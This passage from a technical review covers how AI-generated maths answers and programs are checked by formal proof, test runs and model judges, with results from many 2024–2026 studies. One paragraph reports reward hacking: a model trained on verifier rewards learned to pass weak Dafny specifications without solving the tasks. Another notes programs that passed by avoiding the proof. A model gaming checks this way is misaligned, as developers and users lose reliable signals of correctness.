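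A mistranslation can also rule out the right answer. If the model's translation includes "smallest" but omits "positive", the smallest natural number divisible by 4 and 6 is 0, since Lean's natural numbers start at 0. A prover could then disprove the statement that the answer is 12, so even a checked refutation depends on the translation.

Contradictory assumptions are another danger. Suppose the model writes, "for every positive n below 4 that is divisible by 4, n = 24". No such n exists, so the statement is *vacuously* true, and it would still be true with any number in place of 24.

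All these statements are well formed, so type-checking catches none of the mistakes, but comparing candidates can catch some. The problem has only one right answer, so if the prover proves the statements for both 12 and 24, at least one translation must be unfaithful.

### Selecting by proof: Isabelle and FANS

Researchers first tried this kind of selection with Isabelle, an older proof assistant. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to translate problems and candidate solutions into Isabelle. Their method rejected a solution if its formal version contradicted itself or the formal version of the problem. They report that this picked right answers more reliably than majority voting on all three problem collections they tried, with an improvement of more than 12% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

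*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) applied the idea to Lean. Its translator, trained on about 162,000 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, reasons at length before writing the Lean version. Existing provers then try to prove the statement for each candidate answer, and FANS takes a majority vote among the answers with a checked proof. If the winner has too few votes, FANS ignores the proofs and takes a majority vote over all the candidates. Yao and colleagues added this fallback because a mistranslation can give a wrong answer a valid proof. When a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) is available, FANS can use its scores as the fallback instead.

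| Source of the candidates | Selection without proofs | MATH-500, without and with FANS | AMC23, without and with FANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Majority vote | 33.8%, 36.4% | 12.5%, 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Reward model | 62.6%, 63.8% | 30.0%, 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reward model | 80.8%, 81.8% | 70.0%, 70.0% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements over reward models of up to 1.91% on MATH-500 and 8.33% on AMC23, but these are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points the gains are small, at 1.2 and 2.5. The gain on AMC23 amounts to one question, because the test has only 40.

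Yao and colleagues also tried other translators with Mistral's answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the translator, the method scored 33.8% on MATH-500, the same as plain voting. With their own translator, it scored 37.4% (a point higher than in the main results). The whole benefit of the proofs therefore depended on the translation. Number theory, which Lean's library covers well, showed one of the larger gains, from 61.3% to 66.1% with DeepSeek-Math.

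### Translating once and editing the answer

FANS translates the problem again for every candidate, although the resulting statements should differ only in the answer. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) avoids this repetition with a method called BASE. A solver model first lists eight different answers, starting with its best guess. BASE translates the problem with each answer in turn until a statement type-checks. That statement becomes the base, and BASE replaces the answer in it to make the statements for the other candidates.

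One of their examples asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). In the base statement, the square root of (2 + 4)² + (−6 − 3)² equals `3 * Real.sqrt 13`, which is Lean's notation for 3√13. If another candidate is 2√13, only the right-hand side changes, to `2 * Real.sqrt 13`. A simple search and replace is enough when the answer appears in the Lean statement exactly as the solver wrote it, but here the solver wrote a square-root sign and Lean uses `Real.sqrt`. For such cases, Feng and Shi trained a small model, LeanScribe, which finds the part of the statement that holds the answer and writes a short Python function to convert other answers of the same form. LeanScribe runs once per problem, and the function handles the remaining candidates.

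In the main experiment, BASE didn't look for proofs. It returned the highest-ranked answer whose statement type-checked, or the solver's first answer if none did. Feng and Shi compared it with the same procedure using a separate translation for each candidate. They used four collections of problems and three solvers, making 12 configurations:

| Collection | Gemini 3 Pro, separate and BASE | Qwen3-8B, separate and BASE | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, separate and BASE |
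|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2%, 79.4% | 45.7%, 51.2% | 58.7%, 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.7%, 53.4% | 31.6%, 39.7% | 42.8%, 53.2% |
| AMC-AIMO | 73.5%, 86.7% | 37.8%, 46.8% | 67.5%, 85.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 63.3% | 20.0%, 20.7% | 44.8%, 60.7% |

BASE was more accurate in all 12 configurations, by 0.7 to 23.3 points, and called the translator about a fifth as often. The old procedure was less accurate because its separate translations often produced faulty Lean code, which led it to discard right answers. When the right answer was among the eight, its separately translated statement type-checked only 67% to 88% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 96% to 100% with BASE.

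These results are weak evidence that type-checking identifies right answers. In the distance example, the statements for 3√13 and 2√13 both type-check, although only the first is true. A type-check can only rule out an answer of the wrong kind, such as a set where the problem calls for a number.

BASE also relies heavily on the solver's own ranking. If the translation of the solver's first answer type-checks, BASE returns that answer, whatever happens with the other seven. This must have been what usually happened, because BASE needed only 1.2 to 1.7 translations on average before one type-checked. If that translation fails, BASE can insert the first answer into a later candidate's statement. It still returns the first answer if the result type-checks. Feng and Shi don't compare BASE with always taking the solver's first answer, which wouldn't need Lean and might do about as well.

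#### Selecting by proof with BASE

In a separate test, Feng and Shi required a checked proof for each candidate answer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small prover, had one attempt at each statement. Accuracy with Gemini's candidates was only 31.4% on MATH-500, 13.3% on AMC-AIMO, 11.9% on OlympiadBench and 6.7% on AIME 2024. BASE still did better than separate translation in 11 of the 12 configurations.

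The low scores come mostly from missing proofs. On MATH-500, the prover completed a proof for only 31.4% of the right answers. The stronger models that Klingner and colleagues tested would presumably find many more with 32 attempts per answer, but a problem with eight candidate answers would then take up to 256 attempts.

About 7% of the wrong answers also received a complete proof (1% to 14% across the configurations). Feng and Shi attribute these proofs to translations that turned a wrong answer into a provable statement. At that rate, a list with seven wrong answers would produce about 0.5 proofs of wrong answers on average, compared with about 0.3 proofs of the right one on MATH-500, so a proof by itself would be a poor reason to choose an answer. A stronger prover would prove more of the right answers, but it would also prove more of the mistranslated wrong ones.

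They also put BASE into a pipeline like that of FANS, with proofs, a model that judges whether each translation is faithful, and a majority vote. There, BASE cut the number of translator calls by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8, but accuracy hardly changed: it went from 88.2% to 88.6% on MATH-500 and from 62.7% to 61.4% on AMC-AIMO, and stayed at 13.3% on AIME 2024. The large gains in accuracy from BASE therefore seem to be specific to selection by type-checking.

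With one shared translation, a mistake in the base statement, such as leaving out "smallest", carries over to every edited statement, whereas separate translations might not all make that mistake. But a shared statement makes it easier to notice when two different answers are both provable.

### Measuring translation errors

The 7% figure counts only mistranslations that allowed a wrong answer to be proved. To measure faithfulness directly, someone who knows the mathematics has to compare each translation with the original. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeanSide*, with proofs by undergraduates in a linear algebra course. Students write a proof in ordinary language, and LeanSide splits it into small steps, translates each into Lean and tries to prove it. It then translates the Lean version and any error message back into ordinary language, so that students can see how it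 interpreted their proofs.

Experts reviewed all 137 proofs from the study sessions and judged 56 fully correct. LeanSide had marked 11 of these 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%.

The experts found that LeanSide's translations changed the meaning of only 18 of the 1,038 correct steps, or about 2%. LeanSide failed to verify 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it translated faithfully, or 4%. But the proofs averaged more than eight steps, and LeanSide marks a proof as containing an error if even one step fails. If failures were independent, a 4% rate over eight steps would affect about 28% of correct proofs. The actual share was 20%, perhaps because failures tended to cluster in the same proofs.

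Some of these failures happened because the prover didn't recognize an unusual but valid approach, and others because students left out details that a human reader would supply. A student might write P = UΣV without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices, and LeanSide could then treat them as ordinary numbers. Guo and colleagues chose fast models so students wouldn't have to wait, but stronger provers would probably reject fewer correct proofs. The experts also judged steps by the course's marking scheme, which is not quite the same as mathematical correctness.

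LeanSide mistranslated incorrect steps much more often, changing the meaning of 22 of the 117 (about 19%). In the most common case, a student made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions no longer matched and a faithful Lean translation wouldn't compile. LeanSide was set up to revise each translation until it compiled, so it corrected the student's mistake despite being instructed to preserve mistakes. Lean could then verify the corrected step instead of the one the student wrote.

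This matters for selection because many pipelines use type-checking to filter translations. A translator that revises its output until it type-checks may repair a faulty candidate, and the repaired version may be provable. The 2% rate for correct steps would falsely reassure someone whose candidates are mostly wrong.

Showing people the translation in plain language seems to help them check it. None of the students could write a Lean proof at this level, but their judgments of whether LeanSide had translated their steps faithfully matched the experts' for 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. However, the students were judging translations of their own reasoning, and a user reading a model's answer wouldn't know as well what the author meant.

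Other work from 2026 tries to detect unfaithful translations automatically, usually by asking a language model whether the formal and ordinary versions match. This brings back the weaknesses of written reasoning. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds two mechanical checks, one that evaluates the theorem numerically and one that looks for vacuous statements, such as the one about a positive multiple of 4 below 4. These checks caught mistakes that all the model judges in the experiments had missed, including subtle translation errors and errors in the original text. They work only on theorems that a computer can evaluate numerically or on complete proofs, and passing them doesn't establish that a translation is faithful. For example, the statement that 24 is positive and divisible by 4 and 6 is numerically correct and isn't vacuous. *FaithformBench* (2026) provides a benchmark for the faithfulness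 of translated step-by-step solutions.

Translating advanced mathematics into a formal language is hard for people too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent research result in Lean. A team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of its key intermediate theorem.

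### Proving that a program meets its specification

Proof assistants can check programs as well as mathematical answers. The specification then consists of a *precondition* P, which says what inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition* Q, which says what must be true of the output. If C is the program, the statement to prove is

∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

A formal proof of a program's correctness shows that for every input x that satisfies the precondition, the program's output satisfies the postcondition. A unit test checks this for one x at a time.

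*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the one number in a list that has no duplicate. The precondition is that every number appears once or twice and exactly one appears once. The postcondition is that the list isn't empty, the returned number appears once, and all the others appear twice. The program is only a few lines long, but the proof needs six intermediate results, or *lemmas*, and more than 130 lines.

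Researchers mostly use the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean for this work. Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs) rely on automatic solvers for the routine logic. The programmer, or the model, adds hints such as *loop invariants*, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. Lean requires more of the proof to be written out, but it shows exactly what remains to be proved at each point, and users have to trust only its small kernel instead of a large solver.

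Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, compared the three on 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting methods, balanced trees and shortest paths in networks. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who studied biased judges.) Experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages. The models had to write both the program and its proof, and could revise them after reading the verifier's error messages. A language model then checked whether each verified program used the algorithm that the task had asked for. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share that passed the verifier and the second is the share that also passed this later check:

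| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8%, 40.3% | 26.0%, 24.7% | 9.1%, 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4%, 42.9% | 14.3%, 11.7% | 23.4%, 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of 10 tries with 15 rounds each | 44.2%, 28.6% | 13.0%, 10.4% | 26.0%, 14.3% |

The models did best in Dafny, where the solver handles more of the proof. In Verus they often had trouble writing code that the tool could parse, and in Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes made up lemmas. Revising helped the stronger models, and Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds.

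Some programs passed the verifier but failed the later check because they had avoided the proof. Others used a simpler algorithm than the task requested. A slow sorting method can satisfy a specification that has no speed requirement, so selecting for speed requires another check.

#### When the program already exists

A selector usually already has its candidate programs and needs only the proofs. *Goedel-Code-Prover* addresses this case in Lean. An 8-billion-parameter model first breaks the statement into lemmas. The system tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and discards the whole set of lemmas if any input is a counterexample. It then tries to prove each lemma that remains, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

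Li and colleagues tested it on 427 programs from three benchmarks and proved 62.0% of them correct. Random testing found counterexamples for another 47 programs (11%), and about 27% remained undecided. A selector that treated every unproved program as wrong would confuse the undecided programs with those that had counterexamples. Even a counterexample shows only that the program and the specification disagree, and either could be wrong.

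The 62.0% took a lot of computing. On Verina, the largest of the three benchmarks, a single run proved 29.1% of the programs. The rate rose to 68.8% when a program counted as proved if any of 32 runs succeeded. Each run could take up to 30 minutes. The best of the other systems tested reached 23.8% over all three benchmarks, but the systems didn't all get the same amount of computing.

On AlgoVeri's Lean tasks, Goedel-Code-Prover reached 62.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemini 3 Flash in the original experiment. The two scores measure different tasks, because Gemini had to write the programs as well as the proofs, while Goedel-Code-Prover worked on programs that GPT-5.2 had written and the researchers had checked. Goedel-Code-Prover also had a much larger budget. The result still suggests that proving an existing program correct is now feasible for many textbook algorithms, if someone supplies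 a good specification.

### Specifications written by a model

A model that writes the specification can make the same mistakes as one that writes tests. The faulty counting program from the previous section returned b − a − 1 because the model had left out both ends of the range. A specification based on the same misreading would require the result to equal the number of whole numbers strictly between a and b. Lean would accept a proof that the program meets this specification whenever a is less than b, even though the program returns the wrong count for every such input.

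A specification can be too weak. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

*AlgoVeri* checks some of its harder specifications for contradictions and gaps. It proves in Lean that each clause can be satisfied, and it shows that removing any clause would allow unintended behaviour. The second check shows that every clause is needed, but not that the clauses together are enough.

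Checking a specification by running tests is also unreliable. The *AlgoVeri* paper cites a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of the specifications in the Verina benchmark contained errors, although its creators had tested them. Some of the programs that Goedel-Code-Prover proved correct on Verina may therefore satisfy a faulty specification.

Tan found that models can learn to exploit such faults. He trained a model to write verified Dafny programs and rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted one. The share of the reward it earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this came from programs that met a weak specification without solving the task. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Sampling many programs and keeping whichever one verifies carries a similar risk, even without training,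 because a program that exploits a gap in the specification is often the easiest to prove.

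## Which errors each check catches

Any of the three checks can pass a wrong answer, but they tend to miss different errors. Checking by written reasoning can miss a crash that a single run would expose. A program can also pass a thousand runs and still fail on an input nobody tried.

### Nine common errors

Except in the row on misread problems, the table assumes that the tests have correct expected outputs and that the Lean statement states the problem faithfully. (M) marks a cell where researchers have observed the effect with real models or test suites, and (L) marks one that follows from the logic of the method. An (M) does not mean that the check would catch errors at the same rate with other models.

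| Error | Written reasoning | Running code | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Often catches it by redoing the calculation, but can make a slip of its own. (L) | Catches it if the slip changes the result, because the computer calculates the result again. (L) | Catches it, because a false equation has no proof. (L) |
| Boundary case, such as an empty list | Unreliable, because models misjudge which values a condition covers. (M) | Catches it only if a test uses that input. (M) | Catches it, because the proof must cover every input the statement allows. (L) |
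| Crash or wrong library call | Can miss it when the model guesses what a function does from its name. (M) | Catches a crash whenever a run reaches the faulty line. (L) | Catches it only if the formal version of the program includes that failure. (L) |
| Misread problem | Can catch it by comparing the candidate with the question, unless the model misreads the question too. (L) | Catches it only if the expected outputs come from a correct reading. (L) | Catches it only if the translation comes from a correct reading. (L) |
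| Missing case, such as forgetting negative numbers | Can catch it, but the model has to notice something that isn't there. (L) | Catches it only if a test falls in that case. (M) | Catches it, because the missing case remains as an unproved goal. (L) |
| Unjustified step | Finds many, but missed more in research papers than in contest proofs. (M) | Misses it, unless someone turns the step into a claim to test. (L) | Catches it if the formal proof follows the argument, because the kernel needs a proof of every step. (L) |
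| False cited lemma | Catches it only if the model knows the lemma is false or looks it up. (L) | Catches it only if someone tests the lemma and hits a counterexample. (L) | Catches it, because the lemma must be in Lean's library or have its own proof. (M) |
| Omitted hypothesis, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | Can miss it, because models lose track of earlier conditions. (M) | Catches it only if a test breaks the missing condition. (L) | Catches it, because the proof fails without the condition, unless the translator adds it. (L) |
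| Right answer by wrong reasoning | Can catch it, because the model examines the argument. (L) | Misses it, because the answer is right. (L) | Misses it if the Lean statement covers only the answer. (L) |

Two of the (M) cells on written reasoning draw on *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), which examined cases where models misjudged whether two versions of a C or Java program behave alike. Sometimes the model was wrong about which values an operator covers, and sometimes it analyzed each line in isolation and missed a condition that earlier lines had guaranteed.

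Test suites also miss boundary cases simply because no test covers them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes faults that got past even the extended tests of well-known benchmarks. One HumanEval task is to count how often one string occurs inside another, but none of its tests uses an empty string. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and ran the projects' tests. Incorrect changes, including some empty patches, could pass because the suites had no test for the behaviour in question.

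Running code catches crashes more easily than wrong outputs, because no one has to state the right output first. Crashes are also common. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) collected 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from code that seven models wrote in four programming languages.

Lean can reject a proof even when the facts it cites are true. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests models on proofs about software. For about 49% of the theorems that Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove, the first error Lean reported was an unknown name. In an example from *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model had to prove a standard fact about convex sets and cited a theorem called `convexHull_eq_sInter`. The cited fact is true, but Lean's library has no theorem by that name. *Magenta* (2026) therefore uses a second model to decide whether a failed proof has a mathematical fault or only a mistake in the Lean code.

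An invented citation is harder to spot in an ordinary-language proof, where it looks like a real one. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports fabricated citations and premises introduced without proof, though its own sample was only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A false claim that passes forty tests

Suppose a candidate makes the false claim from the first section, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. Its only support is a list of the values for n = 0 to 39, all of them prime. A script confirms the list:

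```python
from sympy import isprime
all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40))   # True
all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(41))   # False
```

The last line tests one more value, n = 40, where the formula gives 41 × 41. A tester who picked a few hundred numbers below 1,000 at random would almost certainly find a failure too, because from n = 40 on, the formula gives a multiple of 41 whenever n or n + 1 is a multiple of 41.

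A verifier that reads the argument can reject it without finding a counterexample, because forty examples don't prove a claim about every number. It can also find the counterexample by rewriting the formula as n(n + 1) + 41, which equals 41 × 41 when n is 40. A less careful verifier might recompute a few of the listed values, find them correct and accept the argument.

In Lean, a prover can settle the matter by proving the negation:

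```lean
theorem not_always_prime : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

Here `h` is the claim, `h 40` is the claim for n = 40, and `norm_num` proves that 1,681 is not prime. The result depends on the translation covering every n. If the model limited the statement to n below 40, perhaps because the candidate discusses only those values, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it. *Beyond LLM Judge* identifies this kind of narrowing as a common failure that its mechanical checks can miss. In this example, a numerical check would find all forty cases true, and the statement isn't vacuous.

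### A right answer by a wrong step

Now suppose a candidate simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, so running the numbers confirms it, and Lean accepts a proof of the final equation:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
Fraction(16, 64) == Fraction(1, 4)   # True
```

```lean
example : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
```

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because cancelling only works for factors, and the sixes are digits. The number 16 is 10 + 6, not 1 × 6. The valid step is to divide the top and bottom by 16. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, although 12/24 is 1/2. A verifier that checks the step can catch the error in the 16/64 solution, while one that only compares the last line with its own answer will accept it.

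Code can expose the fault too, if somebody first turns the step into a general rule. The rule here is that a fraction with digits a and b on top and b and c below equals a/c. A script can try all 729 combinations of nonzero digits:

```python
sum((10*a + b) * c == a * (10*b + c)
    for a in range(1, 10) for b in range(1, 10) for c in range(1, 10))   # 13
```

The rule holds for only 13 of them, and nine of those are fractions such as 22/22. Lean could also prove that the rule is false. The model or person writing either check has to suspect the step and state the rule behind it, which takes the same kind of reading as finding the fault directly.

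A model translating the whole solution into Lean would be unlikely to write down the digit rule. It would probably prove the equation some other way, as `norm_num` does above. *FATE* (2025) lists a similar mismatch among the errors of models that write formal proofs, in which the Lean proof departs from the preceding written reasoning. If such a proof passes the kernel, the written reasoning is still unchecked.

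### Results and arguments, inference and interpretation

Computing 16/64 checks the *result*, as does proving the final equation. Reading the steps checks the *argument*, meaning whether the stated reasons support the result. Either kind of check can reject the argument about primes, because its result is false, but only a check of the argument can reject cancelling the sixes to get 1/4, because that result is true.

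A faulty argument for the right number matters when the user wants the argument itself, as with a proof, or when someone will apply the method again. It does no direct harm if a selector only has to return a number. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model's solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then gives x = 73 in the next step, which happens to be correct. In another case, the problem asked only for a sum, and the wrong pair, 9 and 20, added up to the same 29 as the right pair, 7 and 22. Human annotators classified the faults in flawed Olympiad solutions for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), and most were logical fallacies or guesses.

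An *error of inference* is a step that doesn't follow from what came before, such as cancelling digits. An *error of interpretation* is a wrong reading of the problem, which happens before the argument begins. The program that counted 3 numbers from 3 to 7 has an error of interpretation, because its formula, b − a − 1, correctly counts the numbers strictly between a and b.

Lean's kernel catches every error of inference in a formal proof, but it can't catch a misreading of the question in the formal statement, just as a test run can't catch one in the expected outputs. A model reasoning in writing can compare a candidate answer or a Lean statement with the question, but its reliability varies. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), two models looked for specific kinds of error in Lean versions of benchmark problems. They found most of the faulty statements but also raised many false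 alarms. They did much better when the Lean version openly disagreed with the original problem, for instance over a definition, than when they had to work out whether the Lean code kept the intended meaning.

When a task is ambiguous, there may be no right answer to show whether a program has misread it. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* also mentions an MBPP task that asks for a program to merge three dictionaries (lists of labelled values) but doesn't specify which value to keep when two of them use the same label. Two programs can keep different values and each have a valid proof that it does what its author intended, so only the person who set the task can decide which is right.

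### How often judges are right

The reasons in the table don't show how often a model catches an error in practice. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having 26 models pick the right candidate from pairs of one right and one wrong, without running any code. Guessing would score 50%. The candidates were programs, repairs to a faulty program, or tests. The problems came from programming contests, and models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the candidates, so the mistakes were often subtle. Zhao and colleagues later used the same pairs to test for bias.

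| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only one of these four models that doesn't reason at length before answering, and it did worst, behind even the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These are 2025 models, and current ones would presumably score higher.

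Tests were the hardest for all four judges to assess. A model can examine the code when it judges a program, but to judge a test it more or less has to solve the problem itself. Models are therefore least reliable as judges when developers use them to screen model-written tests.

Accuracy also depended on the pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 98.9% of the easy pairs and 62.2% of the hard ones. Some of that gap follows from how Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty, which was by how many strong judges got a pair right. In a further test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one among five candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 81.9% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs and 42.5% of the time when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's score also fell, from 73.5% to 44.3%, which suggests that Gemini's wrong programs were harder for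 any judge to recognize.

The benchmark counts a program as right if it passes all of LiveCodeBench's tests, so it can't show whether judges catch errors that those tests miss. *Rethinking Verification* found many such errors using LeetCode submissions.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether individual programs met their requirements, which separates false acceptances from false rejections. The test covered over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. On MBPP, it accepted 6.6% of the buggy programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

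Some of the MBPP rejections may be reasonable, because a short description can have more than one plausible reading and the reference program follows just one. Many others were clearly wrong. Across all the models, 48.2% of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 13.2% reported a boundary error where the code was correct. Asking GPT-4o to also justify its verdict and propose a fix raised its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26.2% to over 70%.

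Running code exposed many of these imaginary errors. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both the original and the fixed version. They overturned the rejection if both versions behaved the same and passed the tests, or if only the original passed. On HumanEval, this lowered the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most models. But the procedure used the benchmark's own tests, which a selector wouldn't normally have.

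Jin and Chen also compared how well the models explained different types of bug, using only buggy programs that the models had correctly rejected. The models gave the correct cause for 81% of the bugs where logic was missing, but for less than half of those where the program used the wrong operator, such as a minus instead of a plus. A model can therefore correctly reject a program but mislead the programmer about what to fix.

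When models check proofs, they seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best models accepted wrong proofs more often than they rejected right ones, while some others mostly found fault with correct proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared models' grades with experts' on a scale from 0 to 7. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few.

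Ospanov and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, with larger penalties for larger differences. Two experts reached 0.76. With ordinary grading methods, every model scored below 0.70, and without the reference solution and marking scheme the best model reached only 0.53. A selector working on a new problem has neither. The results may differ from those for code because errors are easier to miss in a long proof, while a vague one-line task gives a reviewer more grounds to object.

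### Filtering programs by judge or by tests

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, compared judges and tests indirectly. Better checks should lead to better training examples, so they had a model write many programs, chose 70,000 of them with one kind of check, trained a small model on those and measured how well it wrote code.

They tried several ways of writing the tests. For "minimal" tests, the test writer saw only the problem. For "structured" tests, it also saw a candidate program and the minimal tests, and wrote more complete tests aimed at edge cases and untested logic. A model trained on programs that passed the structured tests solved about three percentage points more of the problems. When GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the training programs by reading them, the trained model did about as well as with structured tests.

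The judges and the structured tests chose largely different programs, overlapping on only about a third. Gureja and colleagues take this as a sign that judges detect things that tests miss. They may be right, but each judge chose one program per problem from several attempts, so two perfect checks could differ just as much by choosing different correct programs.

The judges and the tests could give equal training results without catching equally many errors, because a program with a small fault can still be a good training example. In the same study, keeping every program that passed at least 60% or 80% of its tests often produced better models than keeping only those that passed all of them. But when a selector returns a program with a small fault, the user gets a wrong answer.

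A human review of 300 Python samples and their minimal tests gives more direct evidence. The reviewers judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Incomplete tests lead to false acceptances, but the model's tests also seem to have produced many false rejections, because 49% of the programs that failed them passed tests written by junior programmers. The verdicts of the model's tests matched those of the experts' tests barely more often than chance would predict, with an agreement score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The junior and senior programmers' tests scored 0.77 against each other.

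## What an imperfect check does to selection among many candidates

Incomplete tests and lenient judges do more harm when there are many candidates to choose from, because each additional wrong candidate is another that the check might accept.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

Suppose a model draws candidates for one problem one at a time, and the selector returns the first one that the check accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the rate at which the check accepts right candidates, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). Each draw has three possible outcomes:

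- The candidate is right and the check accepts it, with probability pt.
- The candidate is wrong and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The check rejects the candidate, and the selector draws again.

A rejection puts the selector back where it started, so only the first two outcomes affect which answer it returns. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

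If 20% of candidates are right and the check accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. More draws make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that with N candidates the chance of returning a right answer is the figure above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the check accepts any one candidate. The result is the same if the selector draws all N candidates first and picks at random among those accepted. In the example:

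| Candidates | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the selector returns a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

Reducing false acceptances helps more here than reducing false rejections. Halving f to 5% raises the limit to 82%, while accepting every right candidate raises it only to 71%. The limit is much lower for harder problems. If only 2% of candidates are right, the original check gives an accuracy of 16%. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker and a faithful formal statement, every accepted answer is right, and false rejections only increase the number of candidates needed.

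The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate over many problems can mislead. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a right answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The check's error rates can also vary by problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different answers to the same problem, so eight answers gave about as much information on its errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero where the checker only had to tidy up units or percent signs, and highest where it had to interpret expressions such as fractions, roots and intervals. If a checker can't read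 the form of a correct answer, it may reject every correct candidate for that problem, no matter how many are drawn.

### Weak models and limited tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this limit to question whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying many times. The weak model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are right, however many programs it writes. If a strong model is right more often than that on a single attempt, the weak model can't match it.

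The experiment used the HumanEval and MBPP programming tasks. The original tests served as the check, and a program counted as correct only if it passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and several older, weaker ones, generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of the weaker models' programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited sampling.

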